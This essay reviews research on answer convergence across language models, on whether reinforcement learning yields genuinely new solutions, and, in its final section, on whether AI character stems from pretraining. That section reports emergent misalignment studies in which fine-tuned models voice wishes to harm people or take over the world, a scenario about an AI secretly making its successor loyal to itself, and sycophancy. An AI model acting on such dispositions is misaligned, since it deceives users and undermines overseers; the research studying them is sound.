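*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds a comparison with people, which the original study lacked, and finds that models' answers are more alike than people's in all 13 languages tested. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so a user who wants variety gets more of it by switching models than by asking the same one again.

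One-word answers can be compared without a measure of similarity. For 28 of the 96 requests in Parikh's survey of 105 models, a single word made up at least 80 per cent of the answers to each request. The models also share second choices. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 per cent of the answers were mustard, and when they named an inventor other than Edison, 95 per cent were Tesla.

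### Shared text, shared answers or shared tastes

Pretraining text is the most obvious common cause, because companies collect many of the same web pages. Parikh's four base models already ranked the most popular answer first for most requests. The seeds that Samanta and colleagues found also transferred between two model families. *Echo Chamber* adds causal evidence, because doubling one collection in the pretraining data changed which format won.

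Shared text does not easily explain why the models agree with each other so much more than the people who wrote it do. In the 14 categories for which Parikh had full survey results, he gave each model one vote. The models' top answer received 75 per cent of the votes on average, compared with 34 per cent for people's top answer. Pretraining may determine how the answers rank, but something else must increase the top answer's share. Ordinary sharpening in later training could do that without further contact between companies, if their base models start with the same top answer.

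Developers may also train on the same synthetic answers, or on answers from the same few models, such as the two teachers used for Olmo 3's Think data. *Artificial Hivemind* mentions shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possible causes but does not test them. Parikh measured when agreement between models increases by scoring each model on how surprising its answers were given all the other models' answers. A score one bit lower means the answers are about twice as common among the other models.

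| OLMo 3.1 32B | Surprise (bits) | Answers matching the most popular one |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.88 | 23% |
| After SFT | 2.44 | 54% |
| After DPO | 2.18 | 58% |
| After RL | 2.15 | 57% |

SFT made by far the largest difference, although part of that came from the base model learning to give one-word answers at all. A large change during SFT fits the idea that the model copied other models' answers, but it fits the selection view equally well, because SFT is also when a model would settle on the answers it already favoured after pretraining.

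Two DeepSeek models come closer to separating the causes because both descend from one pretraining run. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2 scored 3.23 bits, the third-highest score of all 105 models, and gave the same answer all eight times in only seven categories. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories. Training after the first pretraining run can therefore make a model's answers much more or much less like those of other models. But when Parikh set the temperature to zero to get each model's most likely answer, the scores moved to 1.48 and 2.03, so much of the difference came from how widely V3.2 sampled. V3.2 also had both further training and a new RL method, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

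Similar reward models could lead different companies' assistants to give the same answers even if the companies shared no data. At a low KL penalty, reward models with the same slight preferences would push their assistants towards the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* tested part of this idea by collecting 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and comparing them with the scores from six leading reward models. The scores matched people's ratings much less well among answers that people considered about equally good, so reward models score some answers differently that people, on average, rate about the same. These differences could explain agreement between companies only if they were similar across reward models, and the study compared the models only with people.

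Parikh's results also suggest that reward models contribute little to convergence on one-word answers. DPO and RL brought OLMo only slightly closer to the other models and moved Tulu 3 slightly further from them, from 5.62 bits after SFT to 5.92. Reward models could still have an indirect effect, because the assistants that wrote the SFT answers had often been through preference training.

Nobody seems to have varied all three causes separately. An experiment could take two base models, one trained only on text from before chatbots, and fine-tune each on the same prompts, with answers written by either people or a current assistant. Half of the resulting models would then go through preference training with one reward model and half with another. If the assistant's answers were the main cause, agreement between the models should depend mostly on who wrote the SFT answers, regardless of the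 base model.

### Naming the winner in advance

The closest anyone has come to a forecast starts from the SFT model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a 501-billion-parameter open model and borrows an equation from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a share *π* of answers, its log-odds *L* change at a rate of about

d*L*/d*t* = 2*cgπ*(1 − *π*)

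where *g* is its advantage in reward over the alternatives, in standard deviations, and *c* is a constant for the training method. This is the two-outcome case of the equation that Sinha and colleagues derived for RL without a penalty. A positive *g* means that the behaviour will spread, and a negative *g* that it will shrink. The starting share affects only the speed. With the same advantage, a behaviour found in 28 per cent of answers gains log-odds about 20 times as fast as one found in 1 per cent.

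The developers estimated *c* from one completed run. Before training, they measured *π* and *g* on a few dozen groups of scored answers. They report that the equation correctly predicted whether unwanted behaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards, but give no success rate. They used these predictions to adjust the reward so that it discouraged habits such as unnecessary formatting. A related equation predicts how much each part of the reward will rise. Across 318 runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions from pass@k alone.

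These forecasts concern one behaviour at a time, and an advantage measured on one task may not reflect the effects of training elsewhere. When Reflection AI trained its model on tasks that required follow-up questions, the model began asking unnecessary ones in ordinary conversations. The developers noticed this only afterwards and added a penalty. They also sometimes changed the starting share left by pretraining. The model rarely declined questions it could not answer, so they used SFT to teach it to decline before RL, which needed examples of that behaviour to reward.

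Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, predict the whole distribution of answers, using models that have already had RL on other rewards. Suppose a new reward is a weighted sum of two old ones, with weights *a* and *b*, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities from the two existing models. If all the models start from the same reference model *q* and training is ideal, the new target is

*t* ∝ *q* × (*p*₁/*q*)^*a* × (*p*₂/*q*)^*b*

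If the reference model gives an answer 1 per cent of the time and the two trained models give it 4 and 2 per cent of the time, combining the trained models with weights of one half each gives 2.8 per cent before rescaling. When the new reward was a combination of old ones, the method recovered most of the gain from actual RL, often with errors no larger than the difference between two RL runs. For other rewards, the method calculates a score beforehand that indicates how far to trust the prediction. But it needs several models that have already been trained, so it cannot predict a winner from the base model alone.

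Studies that do start from the base model mostly predict how much RL will help. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL also tend to have a higher pass@k afterwards. Knowing pass@k would not have revealed that Zhao and colleagues' larger model would switch to prose. Their saved models would be good for testing the equation from population genetics. Someone would need to measure each format's advantage on the training questions and publish the predicted winner before running RL.

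## Whether reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model would not

The models in the *Echo Chamber* experiments could write solutions in every competing format before RL began, so RL only changed which format they used. Researchers disagree about whether RL can also lead a model to solutions it would not otherwise have found. Most of the evidence on this question comes from maths and programming, where software can check the answers.

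The two sides often mean different things by a "new" solution. A solution may be new because it was too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples from the base model. It may be a new combination of steps the model already takes. Or it may contain information that was in neither the model's weights nor the prompt, such as the result of an election held after the model's training data ended.

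A new combination of steps is usually also improbable, but RL can make it common without teaching any of the steps. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model has a 20 per cent chance of getting each one right. It will complete the proof about once in ten million attempts (0.2¹⁰). If RL raises the chance at each step to 80 per cent, the model will succeed about once in nine attempts. RL has more difficulty supplying new information, because a pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit per answer. When the model is right 1 per cent of the time, the check gives only about 0.08 bits per answer on average.

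### Why pass@k curves cross

The usual test compares the two models' pass@k as *k* grows. To estimate it for one problem, researchers sample *n* answers, count the *c* that are right and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* answers that contain no right one. With ten answers, two of them right, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no right answer, so pass@3 is 53 per cent. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

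Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test on 1 per cent of its attempts, and after RL it always solves 80 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 80% |
| 161 | 80.2% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful, but from 161 attempts onwards the base model solves more of the problems at least once. In this example, RL has made a fifth of the problems unsolvable for the trained model. The curves would still cross if a trained model gained ten problems and lost twenty, so a crossing does not rule out new solutions. Researchers have to compare the models problem by problem to detect the gains.

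### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on maths problems, along with versions that other researchers had trained by RL. They sampled 128 to 1,024 answers to each problem. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in maths problems with pictures, although the starting models for those tests had already had some alignment training.

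They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves, which let them measure how the scores changed during training. The table gives results for two sets of problems not used in training.

| Training steps | Olympiad-level problems, pass@1 | Olympiad-level problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
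| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Yue and colleagues compared six RL methods on three sets of problems. In 10 of the 18 comparisons, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts, which conflicts with their claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones. All the differences were about two points or less. These results suggest that moderate RL leaves the range of solvable problems roughly unchanged, and that more of the same training narrows it.

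Comparing the models problem by problem gives stronger evidence against new solutions. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed four that the starting model had solved. In these tests, RL produced almost no solutions that had been too improbable to observe before training.

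### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. The base model's success at large *k* could therefore reflect luck.

Yue and colleagues checked whether right answers were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them on the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest, and the trained model to 23. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four. They also removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer with no reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked similar to the original ones. In programming, lucky guesses are very unlikely because a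 solution has to pass a set of tests. Luck therefore probably does not explain why the curves cross, although the researchers read solutions to only a few dozen problems.

### Longer training and wider tasks

Other critics object that the training runs were too short and the tasks too narrow. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper mainly from Nvidia, reports that prolonged RL on a wider range of tasks expands what a model can solve. It argues that base models catch up only in areas their earlier training covered well. The starting model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was not a base model. To keep the model exploring, the developers used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model.

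*The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with *ProRL*, tested two versions of this model. It used 3,404 questions in maths, science, programming, logic and factual knowledge, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved at least once. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside maths, which partly supports the idea that RL adds more where earlier training was thin. However, losses also outnumbered gains outside maths, by 113 to 39.

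ProRL's advantage over its starting model varied by puzzle. On a difficult kind of graph colouring, its first-attempt accuracy was 96 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent on the first attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent. On three other puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tried. Those three puzzles are the best evidence that training produced solutions that were previously too improbable to appear.

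A question can count as a gain or a loss by chance. Suppose both models solve a question once in 4,096 attempts on average. If each gets 4,096 attempts, there is a 23 per cent probability that only the trained model will solve it, and the same probability that only the starting model will. Because chance produces gains and losses equally often, it does not explain the large excess of losses, but it may explain some of the 48 gains.

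*The Invisible Leash* tracked another run, using a common RL method and a similar 1.5-billion-parameter model, and more training did not reverse the pattern. Between steps 30 and 300, gains on a set of olympiad problems fell from 13 to 5, while losses rose from 22 to 61. SFT preserved and expanded coverage better than RL did on the same data. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT on one dataset gained 49 olympiad problems and lost 25, whereas RL gained 25 and lost 61. We would expect this if SFT can add solutions from outside the model. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every *k*.

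### Problems solved and ways of solving them

RL can remove most of the ways a model solves a problem without lowering pass@k, as long as the model still solves it. To measure this loss, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built problems with several valid solutions that software can tell apart. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three RL methods on five kinds of problem. In 14 of the 15 combinations, two correct answers to the same problem were less likely to differ after training than before. In the most extreme case, the model went from solving 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way to solving as few as 22 that way.

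They also sampled GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, eight times on each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were valid, but eight answers to one problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. For programming problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 answers contained between one and four. (Nobody outside OpenAI can compare these results with the base model's, so they do not show that RL caused the sameness.)

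pass@k can also miss a real addition. A base model and its trained version may both solve a problem, but by different methods, one of which the base model would never have used. The comparisons by problem would count this as no change. Storing one example of each solution found during RL and training on all of them equally made the models in this study both more accurate and more varied, so RL does not have to lose the solutions it has found.

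### What the higher scores consist of

A model can also score higher because it finishes more of its answers. Developers limit how many tokens a model may write, and an unfinished answer scores zero. If a model finishes half its answers and gets 80 per cent of those right, it scores 40 per cent. If it learns to finish 90 per cent with the same accuracy, it scores 72 per cent.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from the others in 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with RL from models that already wrote out long reasoning. For each physics or maths problem, Yang sampled eight answers from the model before and after RL. Yang then divided the change in score into three parts: finishing more often, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong all eight times. To allow for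 chance, Yang subtracted from the last part the reverse case, in which only the starting model succeeded.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 per cent of the change came from models finishing more of their answers. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models closed most of the gap with the trained models without any further training. In the 16 models whose starting versions already finished nearly all their answers, physics scores rose by about three points on average, almost entirely because more of the finished answers were correct. Problems that the starting model could not solve contributed at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets.

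That figure should be an upper estimate, because a model that fails a problem eight times may solve it on the ninth attempt. Yang resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and confirmed only about five (3.5 per cent) as solved only by the trained models. A smaller study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), found a similar pattern in 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model failed when it always chose the most likely token, but solved after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts.

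RL may still combine familiar steps in ways the base model rarely would. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this by having a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model write answers to 120 AIME problems. They replaced its most likely next token with the RL-trained model's wherever the two differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions.

| Method | Right on the first attempt |
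|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own likeliest token wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Starting the answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered about a third of the gain. Most of the rest came from the trained model's later choices. This is good evidence that the base model can do nearly all of the work once something else makes the important decisions. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose about 250 of them, or 4 per cent. The base model would almost never make the same 250 choices by chance, but it may not need to, because many other sequences could also lead to the right answer. The result is more consistent with training combining known steps in a new way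 than with it teaching new steps.

It also shows a weakness in another argument by Yue and colleagues. They found that the base model assigns a high average probability per token to the trained model's solutions, and concluded that the base model could have written them. But the average can be high even if a solution contains a token the base model would almost never choose. In a 1,000-token solution, one token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity, the usual measure, by only about 1.4 per cent. Their test also used solutions to only two problems.

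### Rewards that carry no information

If RL mainly brings out abilities the model already has, it might work even when the reward gives no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several such rewards and tested it on MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong solution | 24.1 |
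| A random choice of answers | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about how to solve a problem, so the 21.4 points must have come from something the model could already do. *Spurious Rewards* attributes them to clipping, a feature of the GRPO training method that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72 before clipping applies, but its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random updates therefore tend to favour tokens that are already likely. They made this model reason in the style of computer code more often, which happened to raise its score.

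Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards in RL, describes an experiment in which the Qwen model was given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, whereas Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8 per cent. The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which was newer than the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the Qwen model's starting score was probably too low because of how the prompts were formatted, so part of the apparent gain may have come from the model getting used to the format. The same paper found that random and wrong rewards did little for Llama, or made it worse.

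Memorised tests cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of main pretraining and one from early midtraining, saved answers from each, and assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on the same sets of answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer source.

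| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | End of main pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of main pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | End of main pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

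Mao and colleagues emphasise the best runs, but picking a run by its test score uses information about right answers that the random rewards left out. The averages are much smaller. But a jump from 13.5 to 80 per cent is far too large to be measurement error, so the midtraining checkpoint must have been very close to solving the problems. The other checkpoint was not, although it learned from exactly the same data. How much RL could achieve therefore depended heavily on the earlier training.

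These results support only amplification, but they do not rule out a benefit from accurate rewards. When correct answers were rewarded, two OLMo 2 checkpoints that had both solved 3.5 per cent of the problems improved in their best runs, one to 8.5 per cent and the other to 55 per cent.

### Teaching the parts before the whole

The experiments so far used models whose training data outsiders cannot fully inspect, so nobody can be sure which steps the models already knew. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by inventing thousands of people and their biographies. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned some of these facts during training and read others in the prompt. One skill was linking facts recalled from training, another was linking facts in the prompt, and the combined task needed both. For example, the model might read who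 a magazine's chief editor is, then have to recall that person's business partner and the partner's occupation.

The model was first trained with SFT on either the two separate skills or the combined task. The table shows its accuracy on the combined task before any RL. A "chain" is a sequence of relations, such as editor, then partner, then occupation.

| SFT data | Chains seen in training | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a relation never asked about |
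|---|---|---|---|
| The two separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| The combined task | 90% | 76% | 18% |

(An appendix gives the last figure as 8 per cent, not 18.) RL on the combined task then nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned the separate skills, for all three kinds of chain. The model that had started with the combined task gained almost nothing. A model that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well after RL either.

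Cheng and colleagues then compared pass@k before and after RL, up to 512 attempts. When SFT had covered the combined task, the two scores were equal by 32 attempts, which suggests that RL had only amplified abilities the model already had. When SFT had covered the separate skills, the RL-trained model still scored well above the SFT model at 512 attempts. They conclude that RL can create new combined skills, but only from skills the model has already mastered.

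The result is strong evidence that RL produced new combinations of skills, but no evidence that it added new information. Before RL, the model's first mistake usually came early in the chain, when it had to use facts from the prompt. Afterwards it came much later, and 70 per cent of first mistakes were failures to recall facts from training. RL had improved how the model linked facts without teaching it new ones. But the model could already answer 24 to 35 per cent of the combined questions before RL, so combining the two skills was not new. At most, RL made the combination work on questions where 512 attempts had failed, and the model might have answered some of those without RL if given several thousand attempts.

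### Repeating a skill and switching between skills

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether practising the parts is enough. Their tasks used data structures such as lists and trees, which are standard ways for programs to store information. An easy task was to insert one item into a list and write out the result. A combined task required a series of such operations, each applied to the result of the one before.

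They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by RL on either single operations or combined tasks, for the same number of steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30. The combined tasks came in three kinds:

- repeating one operation, such as insertion
- switching between insertion and deletion
- working on several branches and merging the results

Training on single operations improved those operations but helped only slightly when the model had to repeat one. It gave little or no improvement over the untrained model on switching tasks, and on branching tasks accuracy soon fell almost to zero as problems got longer. Training on combined tasks worked much better for repetition, switching and branching, and about as well for single operations. Tests of switching with OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave the same result, as did a small experiment on calling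 software tools.

Accumulating errors explain part of the difference. A model that gets each operation right 98 per cent of the time will get all 30 right only 55 per cent of the time. But this applies equally to repetition and switching, so it does not explain why switching was harder. He et al. suggest that switching creates intermediate situations that practice on single operations rarely covers. They prove that the error on a combined task can grow with the number of steps and with how rare those situations were in training.

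This result can be reconciled with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the model had to learn the component skills first. In both studies, the model improved at the combined task when RL rewarded it for doing that task, and the Qwen3 model had already had alignment training and could perform the single operations reasonably well. Together the studies suggest that the model needs the component skills before RL, and that RL needs to reward combining them. This is difficult in practice because a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore separates problems that are barely within reach from those the model never solves, and argues that training in a suitable order can extend the range of problems the model can solve.

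The experiment by He and colleagues did not measure pass@k, so it cannot show whether the longer solutions were practically absent before RL or merely unreliable. Accuracy rose only modestly on tests that required skills outside the training, such as handling points in several dimensions. This again supports the view that RL produces new combinations of known operations rather than new operations.

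### What the proofs of 2026 can settle

The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and the leading companies now use far more RL on much larger ones. In 2026 their systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Nobody had written those proofs before, so the models could not have copied them from their pretraining text. This refutes the strong claim that language models can only repeat solutions they have read.

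Formal proofs are clear examples of new combinations, since each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. They need not contain new information in the strict sense, because a theorem already follows from its axioms. The difficulty is finding a sequence of steps that works among an enormous number of useless ones.

But the proofs do not show what RL contributed to finding that sequence. The systems that found the proofs also had SFT, software tools, proof checkers and a lot of computing power for search. A base model with the same tools and many more attempts might have found the same proof. To find out, researchers need a record of the base model's attempts at the same problem, and no company seems to have published one.

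Even if a base model fails at a problem in all of *n* independent attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand failures, the chance could still be about 0.3 per cent, and a large enough search would easily find a solution at that rate.

A test that takes less compute would be to cut a finished proof just before each of its hardest steps and ask the base model to continue from there. The model's training data would have to end before the proof appeared. If the base model often found the next important step, RL at most improved how the system combined steps the base model could already find. If the base model never found one of those steps in many thousands of attempts, but the RL-trained model found it regularly with the same tools, RL enabled the system to find an idea that the base model was very unlikely to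 produce.

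## Whether character and values follow the same rule

Whether an assistant deceives its users or resists being shut down matters far more than whether it picks 7 or 17, but these dispositions might come from pretraining just as number preferences might. Marks and colleagues argue that they largely do. In their persona selection model, a base model has learned to write in the voices of many characters, and alignment training brings out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant.

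### The Assistant as a character

To predict novels, speeches and forum quarrels well, a network has to represent something of what each speaker wants and believes. Pretraining therefore teaches it a large range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and earlier AI systems. Marks and colleagues describe the next step as an update of probabilities. The base model starts with a distribution over hypotheses about the Assistant, for example that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, with input *x* and output *y*, then works as evidence. We can write this as Bayes' rule for a hypothesis *h*:

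new weight of *h* ∝ old weight of *h* × *P*(*y* | *x*, *h*)

A hypothesis about the Assistant gains weight if it makes answering *x* with *y* likely, and loses weight otherwise. The result is still a distribution over hypotheses, so the prompt can shift the character further in each conversation.

This goes further than the idea of a seed distribution, which concerns one task at a time. If the same characters shape an assistant's answers on every subject, training on one subject should change its answers on others.

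Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything an AI system does, that it is the same in every conversation, or that the model always stays in character. They also accept that alignment training teaches new abilities, since no character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools. When an assistant states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they attribute the error to the network's limited ability rather than to the character it is playing. These exceptions are reasonable, but together they make the account hard to refute, because almost any unexpected behaviour fits one of them.

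### One bad habit that spreads

Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In the first known case, researchers fine-tuned a model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in the training data mentioned either.

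On the persona account, someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the model more likely to act like a malicious character. The account also explains why inoculation prompting works. If the user's message in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, because writing it is then just following instructions. Harmless training data can have a similar effect. A model trained to use archaic bird names also began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states.

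A reader objected that Marks and colleagues' theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from badly taught programmers who mean no harm, so the theory would also have fitted a model that learned to write such code and stayed friendly. One of the three researchers replied that the training examples look malicious, because vulnerabilities are inserted for no apparent reason, and denied that a friendly model would have supported the theory.

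The reader is right that a prediction made before the experiment would be worth more. The argument about how rare malice is seems weaker, because evidence accumulates across examples. Suppose that careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to one, and that a malicious programmer is twice as likely as a careless one to write each example. One example reduces the ratio to 500 to one, and ten independent examples make it about even (2¹⁰ = 1,024), while the insecure-code dataset has about 6,000 examples.

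Research on the networks' internals gives more direct evidence on whether the bad character was there beforehand. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity. Researchers could strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment by turning this feature up or down. It is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Marks and colleagues warn that such evidence may make their theory look stronger than it is, because features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. In one comparison, under 1 per cent of the features were specific to the tuned model, but these included some related to refusing requests.

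An experiment with coin tosses also suggests that alignment training does more than choose a character. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin would decide between an easy probability question and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message, it wrote that the coin had landed on the side for the probability question 88 per cent of the time, and on the other side 1 per cent. Over 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences affected these texts even though they were written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the tuned model writes.

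### Changing what a model reads about AI

None of this evidence comes from experiments that varied pretraining. A more direct test is to give models different pretraining text and then the same alignment training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, along with stories of evil machines, about 9 per cent of the text in all. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about high-stakes situations, where the AI chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the good action in the other's. In further versions, the synthetic documents appeared only near the end of training.

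The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI has to design its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the scenarios in these questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on these 2,671 questions. After alignment training (SFT and DPO, with most of the data from OLMo 3), the models were tested with the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

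| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

About four fifths of the effect of including text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining survived alignment training. The text lowered the rate by 35.5 points in the base model and by 28.6 points after alignment training. The effect was nearly as large on 1,503 textbook questions for which there were no synthetic documents. Another 728 million tokens of ordinary training on code and multiple-choice questions did not remove it.

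Text about misaligned AI had a much less lasting effect. When it came at the end of pretraining, a difference of 29 points shrank to 7. When it ran throughout pretraining, the finished assistant behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of that behaviour, but they did not test this. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that more text about malign AI produces a more malign assistant, but this is true only of the versions trained on that text late.

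These results are strong evidence that pretraining text can affect an assistant's choices after identical later training. The evidence about the effect of ordinary web text is weaker. Every question appeared in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50 per cent. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position, so its 45 per cent may partly reflect a failure to choose between the answers on their content. Position bias cannot explain rates of 0.9 or 73.5 per cent, because it pulls scores towards 50.

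It is also unclear how much of a character the documents created. Stories with kind AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, worked much less well than documents close to the test scenarios. Alignment training removed most of the differences between versions on tests of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. The models may have learned little beyond what an AI should do in a certain kind of dilemma. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and used no RL.

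For a developer, the most interesting version is the one that takes the least compute. Adding one billion tokens after the rest of base training, half of them synthetic, lowered the misalignment rate nearly as far as adding documents throughout. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 points. The released OLMo 3 7B also had a low rate, choosing the misaligned action 13.6 per cent of the time with the same instruction, though it was presumably trained without any such documents. It had far more pretraining, and RL as well, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these helped.

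### Harmful fine-tuning in every version

Tice and colleagues then tested whether better pretraining text protects a model from emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked them unrelated questions. All four models became misaligned after training on any of the three datasets. The rates varied, but no model did consistently better than the others. After training on financial advice, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

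The persona account can explain this result, even though it looks like a failure of the selection view. Before the harmful training, the odds of a misaligned choice were about five times as high in the model trained on ordinary text as in the one trained with good examples. If those odds reflect the weight of bad characters, and each harmful example is twice as likely to come from a bad character as from a good one, three examples would cancel the advantage. The datasets contain thousands of examples, so a fairer test would be to count how many each version needs before its behaviour changes, but Tice and colleagues report only the end result.

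The model trained on data with most text about AI removed also became misaligned, so the effect doesn't require stories about evil machines. Bad human characters may be enough, or the explanation may not involve characters at all.

Good pretraining text therefore doesn't remove the need to control later training. Inoculation prompting is applied to the harmful examples themselves, and other kinds of later training have mixed effects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that training models to agree with their own answers generally reduced emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

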